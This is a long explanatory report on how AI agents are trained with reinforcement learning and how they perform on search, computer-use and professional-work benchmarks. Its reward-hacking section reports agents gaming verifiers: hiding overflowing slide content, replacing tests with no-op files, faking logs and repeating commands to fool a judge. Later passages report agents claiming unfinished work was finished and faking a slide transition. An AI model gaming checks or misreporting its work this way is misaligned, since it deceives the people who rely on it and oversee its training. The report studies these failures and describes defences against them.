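They tested the effect by training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using Wikipedia, with and without this masking. An attempt earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model answered 43.1% correctly with masking and 34.3% without it. The same model scored 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search engine. During training with search, it learned to search more often, although the reward depended only on the answer.

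These runs used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. With GRPO, the model learned faster at first, but its reward collapsed after many steps. Search-R1 now scores well below newer systems. *T-Search* (2026) reports an average of 61.3 on seven search tests for its own agent and 14.1 for a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model.

### An open recipe for search agents

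Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bathys* how they trained two search agents, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They released both models and part of the training data.

Their training questions have to be too hard for a single search but still have only one answer. They write each question by starting from the answer. In their example, the answer is 2012, the year *The Dark Knight Rises* came out. They look for three or four facts that together identify the film, such as that Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine all appear in it. Any two of these actors have also appeared together in films from other years, so a solver needs all three clues. They then replace each name with a description that takes a search to resolve. Hardy, for instance, becomes an actor who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*.

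Two agents with web access check each finished question. The first attempts it repeatedly, and the question fails if the agent solves it too often. The second looks for other answers that fit the clues. The system repairs questions that fail and discards those it can't fix after a set number of tries.

In the first of three training stages, the model copies filtered attempts by stronger models. It then learns from whole attempts labelled only as good or bad, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Bad attempts include those that settled too early on a plausible answer and those that kept searching after finding enough evidence.

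The last stage is reinforcement learning, which *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) adapts for long searches. When compaction replaces part of the record with a summary, it splits the attempt into segments with different contexts. The adapted algorithm evaluates each segment in the context the model had at the time and weights it by length. If all segments counted equally, a token in a 1,000-token segment would count six times as much as one in a 6,000-token segment.

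On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the larger Bathys model scored 65.0% after the first stage, 66.5% after the second and 75.5% after the third. The second-stage gain is only three questions, so it could be chance. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of attempts that ran out of time from 26% to 4.5%. However, the score on the Chinese version fell from 75.8% to 72.0%.

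Without the adaptation, reinforcement learning left Bathys at 66.0% on BrowseComp and lowered its scores on three other tests. In the *Glasseek* experiments on a smaller model, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the BrowseComp score from 55.5% to 47.0%, whereas the adapted method raised it to 61.6%.

On the full test, the larger Bathys scored 80.5%, compared with 52.0% for the model it started from, and the smaller one scored 66.5%, up from 18.3%. Training does not explain all of the improvement, because in these runs Bathys also checked its own work and tried again if the check failed.

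### Making tasks and environments

Agents can't practise at this scale on real services because they would send real emails and spend real money, and nobody could reset the accounts between attempts, so developers build imitations. Kimi K3's training used about 51 million sandboxes, according to Lambert, and its environments included mock versions of Gmail, Notion and Slack. A sandbox could be idle for up to 98% of its lifetime while it waited for the model, so the system paused idle sandboxes.

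Language models now write many of these environments. *ToolSpace* (2026) describes the usual order: choose a theme, invent a database, write tools that use it, and then write tasks. For a clinic, the database might hold patients and appointments, the tools might find and book free times, and a task might be to move a check-up to the first free morning next week. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), the model that writes the reference solution can see the whole database. The agent in training has to find the same information through the tools, so the task can be hard for it even though the solution was easy to write.

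Invented tools may behave differently from real ones. *ToolSpace* proposes starting from the definitions of real tools and creating data only when a task needs it. *Agent-World* (2026) instead fills its databases with information from the web.

For computer use, *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes coding agents that write the instruction, the environment and the reward program together, using a shared collection of imitation websites. Many generated tasks are unsuitable. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports more than 24,000 checkable tasks, of which nearly 3,000 were high-quality ones for reinforcement learning. Its agent scored 68.7% on OSWorld, the test of desktop tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which used 40,000 checkable tasks and nearly 100,000 virtual processors, reports 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of that test.

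Smaller projects face large costs too. TMax, an open project that trains agents to use the command line, generated about 14,600 environments, whose tasks range from single commands to workflows of 30 to 60 steps. Lambert puts the sandbox bill for one run of the project's 9-billion-parameter model at about $3,150, plus two or three days on eight servers of Nvidia H100 chips.

The harness is part of the environment as well. In an NVIDIA experiment that Lambert describes, reinforcement learning through the Codex harness raised a model's score on a programming test from 3.8% to 26.4%. The same training through Qwen Code, a harness the model could already use well, raised the score only from 34.6% to 35.2%. Most of the gain with Codex therefore probably came from learning to use that harness rather than from getting better at programming. Kimi K3's developers vary the harness during training so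 that the model doesn't depend on a single one.

Training in more kinds of environment creates another problem, because each kind then supplies only a few examples to each update. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained specialist models in separate areas and then taught a single model to imitate them. On a simulated telecoms help desk, the model scored 55.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 82.7% after reinforcement learning and 92.9% after learning from the specialists.

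### Why checkable tasks improve first

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a run may include millions of attempts. In mathematics and programming, a program can assign the reward by comparing a number with the right answer or running software tests, which takes little compute and gives the same result each time. This is why models improved early in those areas. *CUA-Gym* argues that computer use fell behind because it lacked checkable training data.

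Much office work can't be checked this way. A program can confirm that an agent sent an apology to a customer, but not that the apology was tactful. *OSReward* (2026) points out that computer-use environments have relied on a hand-written verifier for each task, and that many real tasks have no checkable outcome. A model judge can score almost anything, much as WebGPT's reward model scored written answers, but its errors become part of the reward. *CUA-Gym* warns that this noise can make training unstable.

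### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Even a task with a verifier can teach a model the wrong behaviour. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when a model's reward in training rises while its performance on the true objective falls. For example, if three honest attempts fail and a fourth passes the verifier without completing the task, the advantage formula gives the fourth 1.73, the same as it would give a real success. Training then makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely.

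*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a deliberately simple task in which a model has to replace every digit in a sequence according to a table. The verifier checks only the last pair, so an answer can earn the full reward even if everything before that pair is wrong.

Lambert gives examples from larger training runs. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, earned rewards for making slides with the right proportions, and it learned to hide content that ran off the slide and to stretch short slides with padding. The developers fixed this by changing the software that displayed the slides. TMax's agents replaced test files with ones that did nothing and faked programs by producing simulated logs.

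Agents can exploit model judges too. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the fix. An agent can satisfy it by running the same test command several times without changing anything. The paper proposes adding a separate program that penalizes this kind of repetition. Because the program only subtracts points, the agent can't earn extra reward from it.

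Other defences limit what the agent can reach. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron to repair software, it deleted later versions of the code, which contained the human solution, and blocked access to GitHub. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes copying only the agent's expected output into a new sandbox for grading, so that the agent can't tamper with the tests. One model then searches for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and another repairs the verifier. This reduced successful attacks, but the second model can repair only the weaknesses that the first one finds.

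According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data, but not a version of the reward that others can run.

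## How well do agents find information on the web?

Finding information can be easy or very hard, even within one subject. Someone who knows the title of a clinical trial can look up how many patients it enrolled, because one search leads to the trial's registry page, which lists the number. Someone else may remember only a few details of a trial, such as the treatment and the city. That trial's record is just as public, but no obvious search leads to it. A third person may want a report on whether the treatment works, with a source for every claim.

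Researchers can test the first two tasks by asking questions with one short answer and counting how many the agent gets right. A report has no single correct answer, so a grader has to check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, whether the claims are true, and whether the report omits anything important. This takes far longer than checking a short answer.

### GAIA: simple but tedious questions

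*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that people would find simple but tedious. For one of the easiest, the agent has to find how many patients enrolled in a 2018 trial on acne and the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. The answer is 90. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find his astronaut group, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, excluding any who never flew.

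People wrote all 466 questions, mostly from web pages that seemed unlikely to disappear. Two more people then answered each question independently. The researchers kept a question if all three answers agreed, and otherwise repaired or removed it. Only 68% of the questions passed unchanged. Writing and checking a question took about two hours, mainly because each one needed a single correct answer that a program could grade by near-exact matching. The researchers also chose questions whose answers were unlikely to appear in plain text online, so that an agent would have to carry out the steps needed to answer them.

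People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex. GPT-4 scored 15% and solved none of the hardest questions, even though the researchers chose its plugins by hand for each question.

By 2025, agents had closed much of this gap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports tests of 14 models on the 165 public questions. Claude Opus 4 did best, scoring 64.8% at a total cost of $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got one fewer question right, scoring 64.2%, and cost $122. These models are now well over a year old, and OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra include BrowseComp but not GAIA.

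### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

BrowseComp, a 2025 test of obscure facts, has 1,266 questions with short, easily verified answers, according to LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*. Chen and colleagues used it for their Bathys agents.

A question can be hard to answer but easy to check if it gives clues that only one answer fits, as in the film question that Chen and colleagues describe. A checker can look up a proposed name and compare it with each clue.

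*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a question, in which the agent must find a clinical trial of an eczema treatment that uses a strain of *Staphylococcus* from healthy skin. The trial ran at several centres, including one in Chicago, north of Interstate 90. The table uses invented counts to show how a search might go.

| Step | What the agent does | Trials left |
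|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches a trial registry for eczema | 2,000 |
| 2 | Adds the bacterium to the search | 6 |
| 3 | Opens the six records and drops trials with only one centre | 4 |
| 4 | Drops trials without a site in Chicago | 2 |
| 5 | Finds the two Chicago sites on a map | 1 |

The agent would reach the same trial if it used the clues in another order, but it might have to do much more work. If 150 eczema trials had a site in Chicago, an agent that started with the city would have to open 150 records instead of six, so it helps to start with the rarest clue. If the agent wrongly drops the right trial early, at step 3, it will either find nothing or settle for a trial that almost fits. Checking the correct answer, registry number NCT06504160, takes one record and a map.

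Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. In the table below, the 2025 figures come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. R&D World (2026) compiled the June figures from the companies' own documents, and the September figures are from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launch post.

| Date of the figures | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 51.5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9 |
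| November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |

Using several agents also raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% to 88.5%, probably because one agent's mistake doesn't stop the others.

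The differences between the leading models are too small to rank them. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by about nine questions out of 1,266. With a true success rate near 91%, the standard error of a score is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,266), or about 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap. Answers that leak onto the live web can also inflate scores.

### Combining web search with specialist sources

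The last step of the eczema search needs a map as well as a search engine. Du and colleagues built InfoMosaic-Bench to test how well agents combine tools in this way. Its 621 tasks cover medicine, finance, maps, video and the general web, and some span several of these areas. Agents can use 77 tools, such as a trial registry and a source of company data, through the Model Context Protocol.

Language models wrote the tasks from information the tools had returned. Another agent then tried to solve each task with web search alone, and the system rewrote any clue that gave the answer away. People reviewed a sample of the results. Because this process removed tasks that web search alone could solve, the design partly explains the low scores with web search.

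GPT-5, the best of the 14 models, got 38.2% of the final answers right with web search alone. It passed 67.5% of the checks on intermediate steps, so it often found some of the evidence but failed to reach the right answer. The researchers attributed 39.6% of its failures mainly to not retrieving the necessary evidence and 28.2% mainly to drawing too broad a conclusion.

Specialist tools barely changed the overall score, but they had large and opposite effects in different areas.

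| Area | GPT-5 with web search (%) | GPT-5 with specialist tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| Maps | 32.6 | 40.0 |
| Medicine and biology | 53.1 | 43.4 |
| Finance | 41.0 | 30.0 |
| Several areas at once | 41.8 | 39.8 |
| All tasks | 38.2 | 38.6 |

The tools helped with tasks that the web handles poorly, such as measuring distances or reading data about videos. Du and colleagues attribute the weak results elsewhere to agents choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong inputs. Another possible explanation for medicine and finance is that agents lost access to useful web pages, because the single-area tests gave them only the specialist tools for that area. Tasks that crossed several areas are a better test of combining sources, because agents had every tool. GPT-5 still didn't improve on those tasks, although its score fell by only two questions out of 103.

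These results probably understate what current agents can do, given how far BrowseComp scores have risen since GPT-5.

### Looking up the day's news

News is a good test of web search because a model cannot have learned this morning's events in training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with built-in web search for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from new BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. All six chatbots answered the same 2,100 questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

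| Chatbot | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0 |

Accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points when search was turned off. The chatbots still got 51% to 61% right because background knowledge often helped them guess. Random guessing among the five options would get 20% right.

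On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without answer options, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, even with search turned on. The lower figure is closer to what a person typing a question would get. BBC stories are easier to find than those of most local outlets, so accuracy on local news could be lower.

Most of the 1,497 errors were retrieval failures. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot found nothing relevant, and in another 32.7%, it found a source on the same topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots that found English-language sources answered 10–12%.

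Better search engines might not fix all of this, because the model writes the search query and chooses which results to trust. The breakdown of errors is also approximate. Three language models categorized the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in each of the other languages. The chatbots wrote Hindi fluently but often relied on English sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages higher in the results.

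Accuracy fell much further when a question contained a mistake. The researchers changed one detail in each of 100 English questions and added an answer option for insufficient information. One article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation, so a chatbot that matched only the number would wrongly choose 53%.

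Of the four chatbots in this test, Grok 4 scored highest, at 70%, and GPT-5 lowest, at 19%, which is close to chance. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. The results suggest that a chatbot may build on a user's mistake instead of correcting it, but they don't measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers, because the questions were deliberately misleading.

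OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since February.

### Can readers trust the sources in a long report?

An agent that is good at finding single facts can still write a bad report. The report's sources may not support its claims, or it may rely on a weak source when a better one exists. GAIA does not test for either problem because, as Mialon and colleagues acknowledge, it grades neither the agent's steps nor its sources. They note that real users ask less precise questions than GAIA's and that a useful assistant would cite its sources, but that both are hard to grade.

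Studies of shorter answers suggest that a report with many links is not necessarily accurate. Suzgun and colleagues cite research from 2025 on medical answers, in which 30–50% of individual statements may have lacked adequate support from their sources. In their own news study, they told six chatbots to cite what they had consulted. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate. Six chatbots are too few to establish how citation and accuracy are related.

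Checking that a source supports a claim doesn't catch every error either. Suppose a report on the Hindi article about sailors gives the 10–12% figure and links to an English page that contains it. The citation would pass this check, but the report would still misstate what the Hindi article reported. To discover the error, a reader would have to find that article, which the chatbot failed to do.

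Chatbots may also cite a secondary source instead of the original, so a reader can't use the citation to check a quotation against the original. Every question in the news study came from a BBC article, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. The BBC restricts automated access to its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies, so the gap may reflect which companies comply with the restrictions as much as which have better search.

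A high BrowseComp score is good evidence that an agent can keep searching until it finds an obscure fact, which is useful for writing reports. But each BrowseComp question has a definite answer and includes clues that the agent can use to check what it finds. An agent writing a report has to decide what to look for, what to do when sources disagree, and when it has read enough. It has no comparable way to discover that it missed an important study.

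A report also contains many claims, while BrowseComp grades only one answer per question. If each claim in a report has probability *p* of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* claims are correct is *p*ⁿ. For a report with 40 claims, that chance is about 13% (0.95⁴⁰) if each claim is 95% reliable, and about 67% if each is 99% reliable. In practice errors often cluster, because several claims may depend on the same bad source. A completely correct report is therefore more likely than the formula suggests, but one bad source can also make a whole section unreliable.

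## How well do agents operate websites and business software?

Work inside business software is often easier to grade than a research report. If the task is to correct a customer's address, a program can check whether the database contains the new address afterwards. Developers can therefore test agents in much the same way they train them, using imitation software and automatic checks.

### Grading by the final state

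The grading program checks only the state of the software when the agent stops, so the agent can use any menu, shortcut or script that gets the right result.

The strictest test is whether the agent made every change the task requires and no others. A grader that checks only the record the agent was supposed to change will catch unfinished work but miss side effects. The test also has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as the time a file was last saved. Agent-Diff, a benchmark of 224 enterprise tasks, grades agents on changes of state in this way.

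*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, describes a task in which an agent records approved purchases in a workbook while new chat messages change the rules. In a simplified version with invented details, the workbook has one protected row, a printer lease for £400. Colleagues have approval to buy chairs (£300), monitors (£450) and a Salesforce licence (£250). While the agent is working, a message withdraws approval for the monitors. The correct final workbook has the lease row unchanged, followed by the chairs and the licence.

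| Check | Agent A writes the chairs over the lease | Agent B leaves out the licence | Agent C does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease row unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Chairs listed once, at £300 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Licence listed once, at £250 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Monitors not listed | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial score | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Task complete | No | No | No |

Agents A and B make mistakes that real models made on the original task. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote the protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the row but missed the approval for Salesforce.

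Agent C gets half marks for doing nothing, because two of the checks only test for unwanted changes. A grader can avoid this by giving those points only if the agent also made the required changes. XLANG Lab looked for such flaws by having two people and several agents attempt every task before release.

A grading program can also miss mistakes. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the stops, a driving route will pass. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent could upload a project to the code-hosting service GitLab as asked, but publish a secret access key with it. Some tasks had separate checks for this kind of damage. Other results, such as whether an email suits its reader, need a language model to judge them, and its judgments make up about 12% of the total score.

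### Short tasks on websites and desktops

WebArena (2023), an early test of this type, gave agents reproducible versions of everyday websites. OSWorld (April 2024) gave them a whole desktop, including a browser, an office suite and an image editor. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts 369 tasks in OSWorld. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, people completed 72.36% of the tasks at launch and the best agent completed 12.24%. OSWorld's developers attributed most failures to misplaced clicks, not knowing how the programs worked, weak planning and poor recovery from errors.

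Agents passed the human score within about two years. In July 2025, the developers released OSWorld-Verified, a version with corrected tasks and graders (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Claude Opus 4.8 has since scored 83.5% on it, but the human score comes from the original version, so the two are only loosely comparable.

A high OSWorld score was also weaker evidence than it seemed that an agent could use a graphical interface well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks needed only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent could replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. About 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid. The median task took a person only about two minutes.

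### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with support from a grant programme run by Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI models. OSWorld 2.0 has new tasks, so its scores can't be compared with scores on the earlier version.

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 | 108 |
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Average steps for an agent | About 30 | 318 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
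| Average applications or services used per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, and partial credit over about 27 checks |

In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim on an old-fashioned company portal. It reads the firm's guidelines to find the right account codes, collects receipts from an email account, matches them to charges on a bank's website and looks up personal details in an earlier claim. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. A language model plays the user.

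Partial credit separates an agent that almost finishes this claim from one that never opens the portal, but it also overstates how useful the work would be to an employer. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checks scores 96% on a task it has failed, and the check it missed might be whether the amount of money is correct. Epoch AI therefore charts the share of tasks that agents complete in full.

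The two measures are far apart in the first results. All three models could take several actions per step, with a limit of 500 steps.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $26 |

The gap between the two Claude models is only two or three of the 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 made about as much partial progress as Opus 4.7 while writing a quarter as many tokens, but finished fewer tasks.

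Longer tasks were harder for the agents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks a skilled person can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, which the lab defined as an average partial score above 70%.

### Later scores

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Both are partial scores, and the times come from a simulation of how quickly the models would respond.

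The next table shows a selection from the list of published results kept by Steel.dev, a web-agent company. A dash means the list has no figure for completed tasks.

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9 | 41.7 | Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0 | 28.3 | Simular's own agent, at $15.70 a task |
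| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6 | – | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 70.5 | – | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2 | – | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3 | 31.4 | 500 steps |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9 | 32.0 | Meta's own harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7 | 27.3 | 500 steps |

The test conditions differ too much to rank the systems by these scores. Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score than Sai but completed more tasks, so systems without a completion figure could rank almost anywhere on task completion. Most of the companies also tested their own products. Snorkel AI did not, but it helped create the benchmark, as did Simular, which makes Sai.

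The two Snorkel runs are probably the best guide to progress, since the same company ran both with the same step limit. They suggest that by late summer, strong models could finish somewhat under a third of these tasks. Anthropic's 41.7% for Fable 5.1 may be higher because the model is better, the conditions were easier, or both.

Newer models are probably better. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a later version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, though this is also a partial score. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's result that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. That test measures computer use less directly, because its agents can also write code and call APIs, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the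 public tasks.

### Work through application interfaces

An agent can operate an application through its screen or send it commands directly, which avoids having to find buttons. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) compares the two methods on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, they scored about 2 points higher for a third to a half of the cost.

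On office tasks like these, the best agents do almost equally well by clicking or by writing code, and code is cheaper. Clicking is therefore unlikely to be the main reason agents fail so many OSWorld 2.0 tasks. More evidence comes from tests in which agents work through application interfaces and don't need a screen.

Toolathlon, the 32-application benchmark from Li and colleagues' *The Tool Decathlon*, tests whether an agent can carry a job from one application to the next. Agent-Diff focuses on enterprise software and tests agents with and without documentation for the interfaces. Documentation could matter a lot here, because an API has no visible buttons to show what it can do.

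AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications and automates work between them. Zapier knows this kind of work well, but it also has a commercial interest in what customers believe agents can do. The scores below, including those for OpenAI's competitor, come from OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | AutomationBench (%) | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score (%) |
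|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 65.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4 | – |

The two columns measure different things, so they don't show whether agents are worse with interfaces than with screens. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are almost level on OSWorld 2.0 but 14.5 points apart on AutomationBench, so a good score for operating a desktop is a poor guide to how a model will do at Zapier's tasks. AutomationBench scores are also rising quickly, with Anthropic's going from 17.4% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1.

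### How the failures differ

Agents can misread what is on a screen. Artificial Analysis found that the agents it tested lost few points, but most of those losses came from misread values, and the agents usually reported the work as finished anyway. A user who is told the work is finished has little reason to check a spreadsheet for a wrong figure.

Screens can also change while the model is choosing its next action. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. A person would close it easily. The agent correctly finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

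Direct commands avoid both problems, but the agent can produce a result that looks right but is wrong. XLANG Lab often saw this with GPT-5.5, which spent 78% of its effort on code, interfaces and files. One task called for a presentation with a Morph transition, an effect that moves objects smoothly from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 instead made a series of still images that imitated the movement. Claude Opus 4.7, which divided its effort evenly between code and the screen, searched the menus but also failed, ending up with approximate pictures. GPT-5.5 also did worse when a rule appeared only on screens it had skipped.

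The lab cautions that these patterns come from one run per model. The models differ in ability as well as style, so the runs can't show which style is better. Switching between approaches did seem to hurt performance. MiniMax M3, which switched the most, scored zero on 45% of its tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Opus 4.7.

Calls to an interface can also fail because the interface is faulty, as Li and colleagues found with many MCP servers. Screens have an advantage here because a company has already tested them on its own staff and customers.

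Agents made many of their most damaging errors in OSWorld 2.0 by overlooking messages that arrived while they were busy, forgetting details they had read hundreds of steps earlier, or submitting work without checking it. These errors had little to do with either route. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. In a student visa application task, the weaker agents found that financial evidence was missing but submitted the incomplete form, although they could have asked the user for the evidence.

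## How much professional work can agents complete to an acceptable standard?

Researchers who test agents on professional work have to find tasks that somebody would pay for, and then decide what makes the result acceptable. A program can check whether an agent has changed a customer's address, but it can't easily assess whether a bathroom design is good enough to show a client or whether a report would satisfy the manager who asked for it.

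Five tests of agents' professional work differ in how they were designed. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of real freelance projects. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals to write tasks based on their own work. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train AI models. Agents' Last Exam, which the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song announced in 2026, turns experts' past projects into tasks that a program can grade. The Epoch Automation Reports use the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff.

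| Test | Tasks | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, averaging 28.9 hours of a professional's time | A client's brief and input files | Human judges find the work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, averaging about 7 hours | A written request, often with reference files | Experts who don't know which work is whose rate the agent's as better than or equal to a professional's |
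| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | A simulated workplace with files and office applications | The work meets every criterion for the task |
| Agents' Last Exam | Past projects from 55 occupations | A computer on which it can use graphical software, write code and call APIs | The work passes objective checks, without human judges |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work | Roughly the information a new employee would have, a workspace and a Google account | The work meets every item on a rubric that applies to employees too |

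### Buying finished jobs

Most agent benchmarks use tasks that researchers made up. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead bought finished jobs from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site. The researchers paid them about $41 per project for the client's brief, the accompanying files and the delivered work. They added some work they found online or commissioned, and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checking.

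The average project took its freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects raise the averages. The freelancers reported these figures themselves. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and most of those with a known date are from the past five years, so the same work would probably cost more now.

The projects cover 23 of the 64 kinds of work in Upwork's catalogue, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The researchers left out some common kinds of remote work. They excluded tutoring and other jobs that involve talking to the client, and project management because it needs a team. They also excluded search-engine optimisation, which takes months to judge, and back-end programming, which their judges couldn't easily inspect in a browser. Because of these gaps, the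 automation rate doesn't measure the share of all remote work that agents can do. It isn't clear whether the gaps make the test too hard or too easy, since agents are good at programming but might find client meetings much harder.

Three people judge each piece of work independently, and the majority decides. They read the brief, open the agent's files next to the freelancer's, and decide whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equal to the freelancer's, or find it better. Work judged equal or better counts towards the automation rate. Each judgment takes about 11 minutes on average.

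The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They rely on people to judge the work for this reason, and because the Center's automated judge accepted far too much of the newer models' work.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of work marked as a success, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

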